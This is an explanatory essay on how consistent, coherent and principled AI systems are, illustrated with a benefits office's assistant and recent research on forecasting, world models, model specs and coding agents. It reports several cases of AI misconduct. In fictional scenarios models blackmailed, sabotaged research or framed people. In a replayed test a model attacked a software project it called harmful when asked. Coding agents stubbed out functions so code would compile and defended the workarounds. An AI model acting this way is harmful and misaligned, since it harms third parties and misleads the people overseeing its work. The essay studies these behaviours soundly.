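The researchers tested models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, mostly giving each model at least 30 tries at every question. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the share was also higher in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was about the same. In one family of models, larger models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy questions,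 but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size, though these results were quite noisy. The commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, are all well behind today's best, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but doesn't change bias. With ten independent attempts, the variance in the example falls from 0.09 to 0.009. The office can average several attempts before it sends Ana a letter. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't, because it cannot undo its first attempt.

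### Stable answers that conflict

Current models can be more consistent than people when someone rewords a question. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reworded questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. A model called Scout did so about 90 per cent of the time, and the other eight models always did.

But steady answers can still conflict with one another. Scout repeated its answers to personality questions more reliably than people did, yet it also agreed with opposing statements more often. A model that is steady in one respect also may not be steady in another. Reversing the order of the answers to a survey question about attention to politics changed the share of people who chose a particular answer by 4.4 percentage points. The change was 10.6 points for a Mistral model and at most half a point for three other models.

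A test that only repeats or rewords questions would therefore miss the problem with Ana and Ben, because the assistant might refuse Ana and pay Ben in every one of a hundred runs.

### Betting against a forecaster

Forecasts allow a stricter test, because the rules of probability specify how answers to different questions must fit together. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a law will pass and 0.5 that it will not. A bettor who treated these numbers as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the law passes, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. The bettor would spend $1.10 and get back one dollar whatever happened.

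Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster's probabilities for a finite set of events rule out a Dutch book if and only if they fit some probability distribution. A researcher can therefore find a contradiction without waiting to see whether the law passes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks on this idea. A set of forecasts failed a check if it was at least as inconsistent, by their measure, as 0.6 and 0.5 are in the example. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed the check comparing forecasts for an event and its opposite on 58 per cent of questions from prediction markets and 52 per cent of those from news articles.

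Most of the ten checks look for contradictions, but some also bear on whether a model's answers support one another. If a model puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 0.5, and the chance that house prices will rise if there is a cut at 0.8, it should put the chance of both at

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

A model that outputs 0.2 has not applied its own view of how the cut would affect prices. o1-mini failed this check on 41 per cent of the market questions and 66 per cent of the news questions.

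The check on related events was also a better guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, its correlation with forecasting error was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster with no information about the world can pass the check on opposites by answering 0.5 to every question. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

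These results describe models from 2024. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on how a share price would move the next day. They divided the possible movements into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and every combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. Each question went to a separate session. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one happening. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

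Their measure, which they call incoherence, is the profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee, as a share of the total stake. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 5 per cent. The fifteen models ranged from 0.2 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, although the more consistent models were generally more accurate. An older open model was more consistent than several much stronger ones, so consistency does not simply follow from general ability. However, all the questions concerned share prices, and the ranking could differ on other subjects.

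Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. Adding that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made its forecasts less consistent. Inconsistency rose most when the user expressed optimism about the share or offered an uninformed guess of 70 per cent. Irrelevant remarks could raise the measure of inconsistency about tenfold. Real information, such as a news headline about the company, could also make the forecasts less consistent.

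Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same in every run. Most of these contradictions persisted across runs, so an office that relied on repeated runs to catch them would have found very few.

### Contradictions in plain view

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the inconsistency nearly disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks that compare the probabilities of different outcomes of one event. These scores fit the same pattern if the models saw the outcomes side by side.

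Models can also repair existing contradictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reconciling conflicting forecasts. One method, which used a language model without special training for the task, removed every violation of the rules they checked but made the forecasts about 4 per cent less accurate.

The rules of probability show that 0.6 and 0.5 conflict, but not which number is wrong. The model could change the 0.5 to 0.4 or the 0.6 to 0.5. If the 0.6 rests on an old poll and the 0.5 on a new one, changing the 0.6 is better, but only someone who knows the reasons for both forecasts can tell. Similarly, the assistant could make its decisions consistent by paying Ana or by taking Ben's money away.

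This is encouraging if we want systems that strive for order, in Queloz's sense of tending to detect and correct conflicts. Models can do this when they are given the conflicting answers together. They have much less opportunity when the answers come from separate sessions and nobody compares them, as in Ana's and Ben's cases.

Reminding a model of a judgement may not stop it from acting against that judgement. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that, in a replayed test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project just as often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person as when it wasn't. When asked separately, the model often called such an attack harmful.

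### Whether a new fact reaches its consequences

An assistant can avoid every contradiction by leaving some questions unanswered. Suppose the government raises the required period of contributions from ten years to twelve, and the office trains its assistant on the new rule. The assistant should also change its answer about a claimant with eleven years of contributions, even though the training never mentioned one. If it can state the new rule but has no answer about her, its knowledge isn't comprehensive. If it still grants her claim, its knowledge isn't consistent either.

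In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this requirement from resistance to irrelevant changes. A model should not change a factual answer because of a user's opinion, but when it is given a new fact, it should change every answer that depends on that fact. A test needs both irrelevant and relevant changes, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the irrelevant ones and fail on the relevant ones.

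Pres and colleagues list incomplete logical generalisation among the failures that persist in the largest models. They cite a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues, which found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model with this weakness might learn from its training that the owner of a bakery is Cleo, but be unable to say what Cleo owns. Its answers would not contradict each other, but it would be missing a fact that follows directly from one it learned. Amodei hoped that models would use the connections between facts to fill gaps in their training data, and this weakness limits how far they can do so.

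Pres and colleagues argue for a research programme and report no new measurements of how often this happens in current models. In the meantime, the office can give the assistant the current rules with every claim, so that it has to apply a rule it can read instead of recalling one and working out everything that has changed.

### What ordinary training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict text written by people who disagree with one another. Queloz reports that GPT-3.5 completed "the best type of pet is a" with "dog" 59 per cent of the time and "cat" 19 per cent. Those figures may be good predictions of what people write, but they aren't a single view about pets. The model absorbs conflicting statements of fact in the same way.

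Fine-tuning on chosen example answers favours answers that are internally consistent. But each example shows only one question and its answer, so the model can learn to make each answer consistent without learning to check it against its answers to other questions.

Human feedback adds a slightly wider check, because raters are also likely to mark down an answer that contradicts something they believe. They will notice a conflict with an answer given to another user only if they have seen that answer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and use its scores to guide further training.

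Suppose Ana's refusal and Ben's award are both polite, clear letters that cite real rules, and each earns a reward of 9 points out of 10. Training adds up the points, so the pair earns 18. The pair would earn no more if the two decisions agreed.

Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that scores related answers together:

total = ordinary reward + λ × consistency.

In a simple version, consistency is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they conflict, and λ is the number of points a conflict subtracts. With λ = 5, the two letters earn 18 − 5 = 13 points. If the assistant instead paid both claimants, and its letter to Ana earned only 8 points, the pair would earn 17, so training would favour paying both.

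It would equally favour refusing both if those letters earned 17 points. A model could also avoid the penalty by telling everyone that it cannot decide. Pres and colleagues recognise this danger, so they want to keep the ordinary reward for useful and specific answers. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Consistency training can spread a model's existing bad habit to cases where it used to behave well.

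Queloz also distinguishes an answer that happens to be consistent from one that a model reached by relying on how the facts fit together. Training that penalizes conflicts reinforces both equally, so researchers would have to test the model on relationships that the training left out to find out which kind it produced.

### What direct training has achieved

Yuan and colleagues trained a model specifically to reconcile forecasts:

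1. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones. They include the opposite event, a set of alternatives that covers every outcome, and broader and narrower versions of the event.
2. GPT-5.1 forecasts each of these events separately, using web searches, and records its reasoning.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises each probability.

Training penalized the smaller model for forecasts that were inaccurate, inconsistent, or too far from the originals. Yuan and colleagues then tested it on questions published after its release. The table compares its results with those of other methods by the change in three measures: forecasting error, how far probabilities that should add up to 1 missed that total, and how far the probability of a narrower event exceeded that of a broader event that includes it.

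| Method | Forecasting error | Failure to add up to 1 | Narrower event rated likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The trained model left some inconsistency, but it improved accuracy the most. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the probabilities, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. This is some evidence that the reasoning helped the model decide which forecasts to change. The comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning about related questions from that of each question's own reasoning, so it can't show exactly how much the answers supported one another.

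The method depends on knowing which questions are related, and it handles only small groups and three types of relationship. In the benefits office, someone would first have to recognise that Ana's and Ben's files were related. With thousands of claims, finding the related files may be harder than applying the method to them.

Other results suggest that making a model more consistent on one logical relationship does not reliably make it more consistent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after a small model was trained to forecast events, its inconsistency on the sure-loss measure fell by 15 per cent overall. It fell by 67 per cent on whether one event implied another, but rose by 46 per cent on an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues had tried to correct a model's forecasts by generating related questions and adjusting the answers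 to fit. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks the method targeted, but not reliably on others, and were not reliably more accurate.

### A very large consistent proof

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced that AI agents had produced a computer-checked proof far larger than any reasoning in these tests. It covers the complete classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians had already proved in about 15,000 pages. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days. Their work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

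The result has the qualities the assistant's decisions lack. The proof's steps support one another, and because the theorem covers every finite simple group, a missing case would leave the proof incomplete. Neural networks can clearly contribute to a large, orderly body of thought.

Much of the credit for the order belongs to the checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. Imagine a proof of 1,000 steps and an agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting them all right is

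0.97¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000000000006.

If a checker rejects every wrong step and the agent gets up to five independent attempts at each, the chance that it completes the proof is above 99.99 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent might fail some however often it tried. But the example shows how a checker can help a system that is usually right produce finished work that is right throughout. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam scored 100 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could benefit in the same way if something could recognise the successful attempt.

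The checker could reject a step but could not write a better one, so the agents had to do that across an enormous amount of mathematics. Where a published argument was wrong, the finished version needed one that worked. The mathematicians who wrote the original proof also deserve credit for its overall plan, and the staff who directed the agents deserve credit too. The achievement is evidence of what agents can do with people, a plan and a checker. It is weaker evidence of how consistent the same models would be if they answered the same questions in separate conversations.

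A proof checker also cannot check whether a formal definition means what mathematicians intended, so people have to read the definitions and the final statement. The benefits office would face a larger version of this problem. If the office wrote its rules in a form a computer could apply, a program could compare each new decision with all earlier ones and flag Ana's refusal as soon as the assistant paid Ben. But the program could not determine whether ten years of contributions should excuse a gap, or whether the assistant had counted Ana's years correctly from her payslips.

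## Do a model's answers follow from a few stable principles?

An assistant could remove every conflict between its decisions by adding an exception for each one. But its decisions would then rest on hundreds of small rules, and nobody could predict how it would decide the next unusual claim. Such an assistant would do badly on principledness and parsimony, two of Queloz's five dimensions.

Suppose the office lets the assistant make emergency payments for "hardship", and no written rule predicts which applicants succeed. The assistant may be following no principle, so that the same file succeeds one day and fails the next. It may be following an unwritten principle, such as paying anyone with savings below 500 euros. Or it may be following many local rules, with one savings limit for tenants, another for homeowners and another for applicants whose letters mention an illness. Past decisions,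 however many there are, are often not enough to show which is true, but an auditor can begin to find out by resubmitting files unchanged and then varying one detail at a time.

### Two laws for one orbit

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, show why with an object that circles a fixed centre. One possible law is gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance r. Another is a spring-like pull that grows with distance:

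gravity: acceleration = 1/r²

spring: acceleration = r

At a distance of 1, both laws give an acceleration of 1. An object that starts there at the right speed for a circular orbit follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even a perfect recording of a million orbits could not show which law applies.

A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If someone releases the object from rest at a distance of 2, it accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted positions differ by about 0.14. If the typical measurement error is 0.1, someone who infers the law from one release will be wrong about one time in four. Averaging ten releases reduces the chance of a mistake to about 1.5 per cent.

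The city's heating grants had the same problem. Income and postcode led to identical decisions until expensive flats opened in a poor postcode.

### A network trained on orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of force.

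They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Vafa and colleagues then looked for Newton's law,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Their method, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

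1. Train the finished network a little further on a new task whose answers depend on the postulated law, such as stating the force on a planet. Give it only a few examples.
2. Ask it about cases that the examples don't settle. It has to extend them in whatever way its earlier training favours.
3. Check whether its answers fit the law. For forces, a program can search for a short formula that matches them, which is called symbolic regression.

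Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the network got the rest badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the forces in thousands of simulated systems and took five random samples of its predictions for other systems. The search for a formula returned a different one for each sample. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities instead of the orbits, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

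Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one retrained network, and a single complicated function can yield five formulas if the search for a formula fits accidental features of each sample. The experiment is good evidence that the network's answers about force followed no simple law, but weaker evidence that the network had several laws.

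A similar experiment with the board game Othello shows more clearly what a network can learn instead. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same moves. This unstated principle is general enough for choosing legal moves but is a poor basis for working out who has more pieces.

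### Newton's law or Kepler's ellipse

Retraining a network to test it may damage what it had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged. They recorded its internal activity and looked for a weighted sum of that activity that gave the force. On unfamiliar orbits, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. The formula they recovered contained Newton's 1/r² and a remainder. Every star in the retraining examples had the same mass, and retraining weakened the network's record of distance and speed.

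But a network doesn't necessarily use everything that researchers can read from it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) makes this point and reports that four of six untrained networks passed a threshold its authors had previously used. Internò and colleagues have a partial answer, because a weighted sum of the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so training had made the force easier to read. Their result still doesn't show that the network calculated a force to predict an orbit.

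Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the original failure. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols and learned only roughly which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

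With 100 past positions, the network's activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force better than the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but fitting an ellipse requires more of the orbit.

The networks given more of the past as input also predicted better. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. Amodei expected models to learn rules because a rule is simpler than a long list of answers. These networks did learn rules, but which rule they learned depended on how far back their input went.

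Kepler's ellipse is a single principle that covers every orbit in the data, not a collection of local rules. But its scope is limited, because it cannot predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine halfway through an orbit. Even the Newtonian network had learned less than Newton's full law, because every sun in its training data had the same mass.

### Asking current models to find a law

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor. All three models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics, but to apply a law it can state, a model must also recognise that a case falls under that law.

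*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) later tested stronger models in 22 simulated worlds with invented physical laws. In each world, a model chose experiments, studied the results, and submitted a program to predict motion and an explanation in words. It passed only if both were good. The best of the 11 models passed about half the worlds but consistently failed those that contained something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations.

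In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in 14 worlds that each had one altered law, without telling the models there was anything to find. GPT-6-Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6 per cent.

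In one world, red and blue balls changed colour when they collided. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been switching to the other colour. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which ruled out switching. Like releasing an object from rest, this experiment distinguished between two explanations that had both fitted the earlier observations.

More often, the model stopped too early. Its evidence supported its claims in 97.6 per cent of reports, but only 19 per cent of reports stated the whole law. In one case it showed, and claimed, only that the red balls it tested attract each other. It did not establish how the force changes with distance or whether other red balls behave the same way. Raising the budget from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

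Other language models graded the explanations in both studies, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Discovering a law is also harder than applying one, and a benefits office can give its assistant the rules.

### When the written principles conflict

Developers do something similar for their models' conduct by writing principles in a document, often called a constitution or a model specification, and using it in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether such documents settle hard cases.

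The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write, for each pair, a request that made it hard to satisfy both values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also produced versions in which the user leaned towards one of the two values. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

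Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed all 12 answers on it. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often models diverge in ordinary use.

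Models from different companies have different instructions, so their disagreement need not mean that any of them lacks principles. Disagreement among the five OpenAI models is more informative because they shared one published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was itself one of the five, judged whether the five models' answers complied with it. When the five models gave similar answers, all five answers failed or were doubtful in 0.7 per cent of cases. When they disagreed most, this happened in 9.7 per cent of cases. If five very different answers all break the specification's rules, there may be no answer that the rules allow.

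Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts in the specification. It told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. Models could not follow both principles when a request might come from either a researcher or someone planning harm. In other cases the specification gave too little guidance. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges found all the answers equally compliant. The judges also disagreed with one another, with any two agreeing on 68 to 77 per cent of answers.

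In these cases, the document lacks the needed principle. Value pluralists would not expect anyone to find a general ranking that fills every such gap, but a developer can still decide what a model should do in a particular kind of conflict and write that down.

### A matched pair

In one case, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Yet their specification included an instruction to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model wrote a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Zhang and colleagues regard the refusal as inconsistent with that example.

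The models may have been following an unstated principle against making a false case on a matter of health. The essay would have to argue for a false conclusion, but a business plan for a harmful product need not contain a false sentence. An auditor could test this by also requesting an essay arguing that smoking is harmless and a business plan for a company that sells herbal alternatives to vaccines. A model that follows the principle should refuse both essays and write both plans. If it writes the smoking essay, or refuses only the requests that mention vaccines, it probably has a rule specific to vaccines.

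### Training on reasons or on cases

Developers can try to give a model general principles by including reasons in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on examples of good behaviour alone. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases on average.

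| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |

The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This worked as well as the larger set of scenarios but used about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of misconduct. If the model had learned only how to behave in a certain kind of scenario, training it on something as different as giving advice would have helped little.

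This is fairly good evidence that reasons carry over further than cases. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons, because the answers that contained them may also have been better in other ways. In the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

In another matched comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, before the new training, was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A principle against sabotage would apply whatever the AI's name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, under another name, the model defaulted to behaving like the AIs in stories it was trained on. If so, its good conduct depended partly on playing the character of Claude. A similar gap remained after the improvements, as even the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers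 when asked what it thought and what Claude thought.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs, which cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar experiments on another model, in which training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made no substantial difference to results on realistic chat and agent tests. The two companies used different models and documents, so one result does not refute the other, but such training clearly doesn't always help. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, so they cannot rule out others in which Claude would act harmfully. They also say they have no systematic evidence about how well their methods will work on more capable models.

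### People use local rules too

Kepler predicted orbits very accurately without a law of force. Most experienced clerks work largely from habit and remembered cases, and many would struggle to state the principle behind a decision that everyone accepts as right. If local rules are good enough for people, it seems unfair to expect more of a machine.

This is a good reply to the claim that a system with local rules cannot be thinking, but a less convincing reason for the office to lower its demands. Offices have written rules, supervisors and appeals partly because clerks would otherwise each follow their own habits. And a supervisor who can anticipate a clerk's rules of thumb would be unlikely to guess that an AI assistant's behavior depends on what it is called.

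Clerks can also turn a habit into a principle when someone challenges it. If a supervisor asks why a clerk treats tenants and homeowners differently, the clerk has to give a reason or stop, and the supervisor can hold her to the answer next time. An AI assistant may give an equally good reason, but it will not carry over to the next session unless the office adds it to the instructions.

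## What a broader standard would require in different uses

Queloz rejects a single standard for all AI. He argues that the need for systematicity depends on which model people are using, which function systematisation has to serve, and for whom. For example, a Go program can be excellent without giving a reason for any of its moves, and it harms nobody if it plays differently tomorrow, whereas Ana may lose her income if a benefits assistant changes its decision.

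The function matters most because it determines which of the five dimensions to insist on. People who check whether decisions are fair need general principles that the system applies consistently. People who want to understand an output need to see how it connects with other claims, and it helps if a few principles cover many of those claims. People deciding whether to accept a claim need consistency and coherence, and scientists will usually want comprehensiveness as well.

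Requiring every model to serve every function for everyone would be too demanding. The Go program would need a convincing personality, and each explanation would have to suit both a schoolchild and a maths teacher. Queloz points out that a wider audience shares fewer concepts, interests and assumptions, which leaves less to base an orderly account on. The standard would also fail if no model had to serve any function for anyone, because the office could then refuse Ana and pay Ben, and Ana would have no grounds to object.

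Between the extremes, people may need different things from the same system. Ana wants a decision she can contest, while the office may want a short letter it can send quickly. Queloz does not say whose need comes first. It seems reasonable to start with people who, like Ana, cannot go elsewhere. Queloz also proposes no tests or pass marks, so an auditor could not yet use his account to fail a system.

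### Decisions about people

A test of the benefits assistant has to compare decisions, and an office could copy the design in Priest's *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026). Priest instructed language models to rewrite complaints by US bank customers in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, incomes, education levels and places, without changing any facts. Three AI systems, two of them small OpenAI models, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Such differences remained when Priest looked only at rewrites in which independent checks found no important factual change.

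Priest also altered the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to such changes than to changes in style, so they were not ignoring the letters. To catch the conflict between Ana and Ben, the office would also need pairs of different claimants whom its rules should treat alike.

The explanation has to give Ana the true reason for her refusal and show how widely that reason applies. Sheh and Monteath use the term "teaching" for explanations that go beyond one decision, such as how much a fact would have to change to reverse the result, or which other cases the system treats as similar. Information about similar cases might have led Ana to Ben's.

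Such answers would be more reliable if the language model only extracted the facts and a separate set of rules made the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a version of this in which a probabilistic model built from the conditions in the statute works out eligibility and records which conditions the claimant met.

Courts need the same dimensions, but rigid consistency worries some lawyers more than inconsistency does. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and found that precedent strongly affected its decision. Eric Posner later discussed such experiments in a lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. A sympathetic defendant influenced human judges slightly, but not the AI. In another experiment, AI models applied the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs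 a dispute without a mistake, while human judges were inconsistent. Posner suggested that the AI's strict rule-following might be a weakness, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

If courts must make principled decisions, a court that counts sympathy must say so and extend it to the next defendant in the same position. This requirement does not settle whether sympathy should count.

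### Hypotheses, lessons and companions

Scientists require the most systematicity, because they want a hypothesis to do well on all five dimensions. A good test is to have the model predict the outcome of an experiment for which rival hypotheses give different predictions. For example, the laws of gravity and of a spring predict different motions for an object released from rest. The model should state which observations support its hypothesis and which would refute it.

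A faithful account of how the model arrived at the idea matters less here than it does for Ana. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the structure of benzene, but chemists could test the structure independently of the dream and accepted it for other reasons. Ana cannot test whether she deserved her refusal by experiment, so she depends much more on the reasons given for it.

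A tutor needs coherence and parsimony. It can leave a great deal out, but a simplification may contradict a later lesson. For example, a tutor might tell a child that multiplying makes numbers bigger, then two years later ask the child to multiply six by a half. If the child has met only positive numbers, "multiplying by two or more makes these numbers bigger" is nearly as short and never has to be unlearned. Teachers could check for such conflicts by asking the tutor about the same topic at several levels. They would also have to give pupils new problems some weeks later, because a coherent, simple lesson can still fail to teach them anything. Queloz adds that an AI tutor can adjust how systematic its explanations are to suit what a pupil wants.

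People who use an AI companion mostly need consistency, because contradictions spoil the impression that they are talking to someone. Queloz cites a study in which people who saw companion chatbots as more conscious and humanlike also tended to report greater social benefits. That is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a companion's company may be more inclined to think it has a mind. A tester could talk to the companion for several weeks and check whether it stays consistent with its account of itself and with what the user has told it. It would fail if it asked how the user's father was after the user had mentioned his death. It can also fail if its consistent personality convinces a lonely user that it loves them, so its explanations have to be honest about what kind of system it is.

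### Code that somebody has to extend

Queloz says that it is fine for a coding model to come across as a mere pattern matcher, because programmers do not need it to seem to have a mind. Agents now do far longer programming jobs than they did when he wrote this, so we can see how much order such jobs require.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, who works at Anthropic, used a then unreleased Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. A second file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Two other copies of Claude reviewed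 each change against these documents without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

The copies did not follow good practice on their own. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

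The new version passed the whole test suite, with more than a million checks, on every platform. Sumner has since counted 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all now fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a check contained code that the program needed, and Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program.

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code to check a million new lines. His doubt is reasonable because the tests were better suited to showing that the new program behaved like the old one than to finding bugs the two shared, and they also missed 19 differences between them. He also calls the new lines unreviewed, but copies of Claude had reviewed them and Sumner had read many himself.

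Queloz's remark holds in the sense he intended, since nobody needed the 64 copies to seem like one mind. But Sumner did need their code to follow shared principles, and he had to have those principles written down and enforced. Much of the order in the code also came from the old program, whose architecture the copies were told to preserve.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested agents without that help. An agent builds a small program to its own design, then has to extend it several times as new requirements arrive. At each stage it sees only the code, not the earlier conversation. The researchers measured how much of the program's complexity had piled up in its most tangled functions. They gave each function a weight,

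weight = number of branching paths × √(lines of code),

and calculated the share of the total that belonged to functions with more than ten paths. One function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200. Ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each also weigh 200 together, so a program made of these eleven functions would score 0.5.

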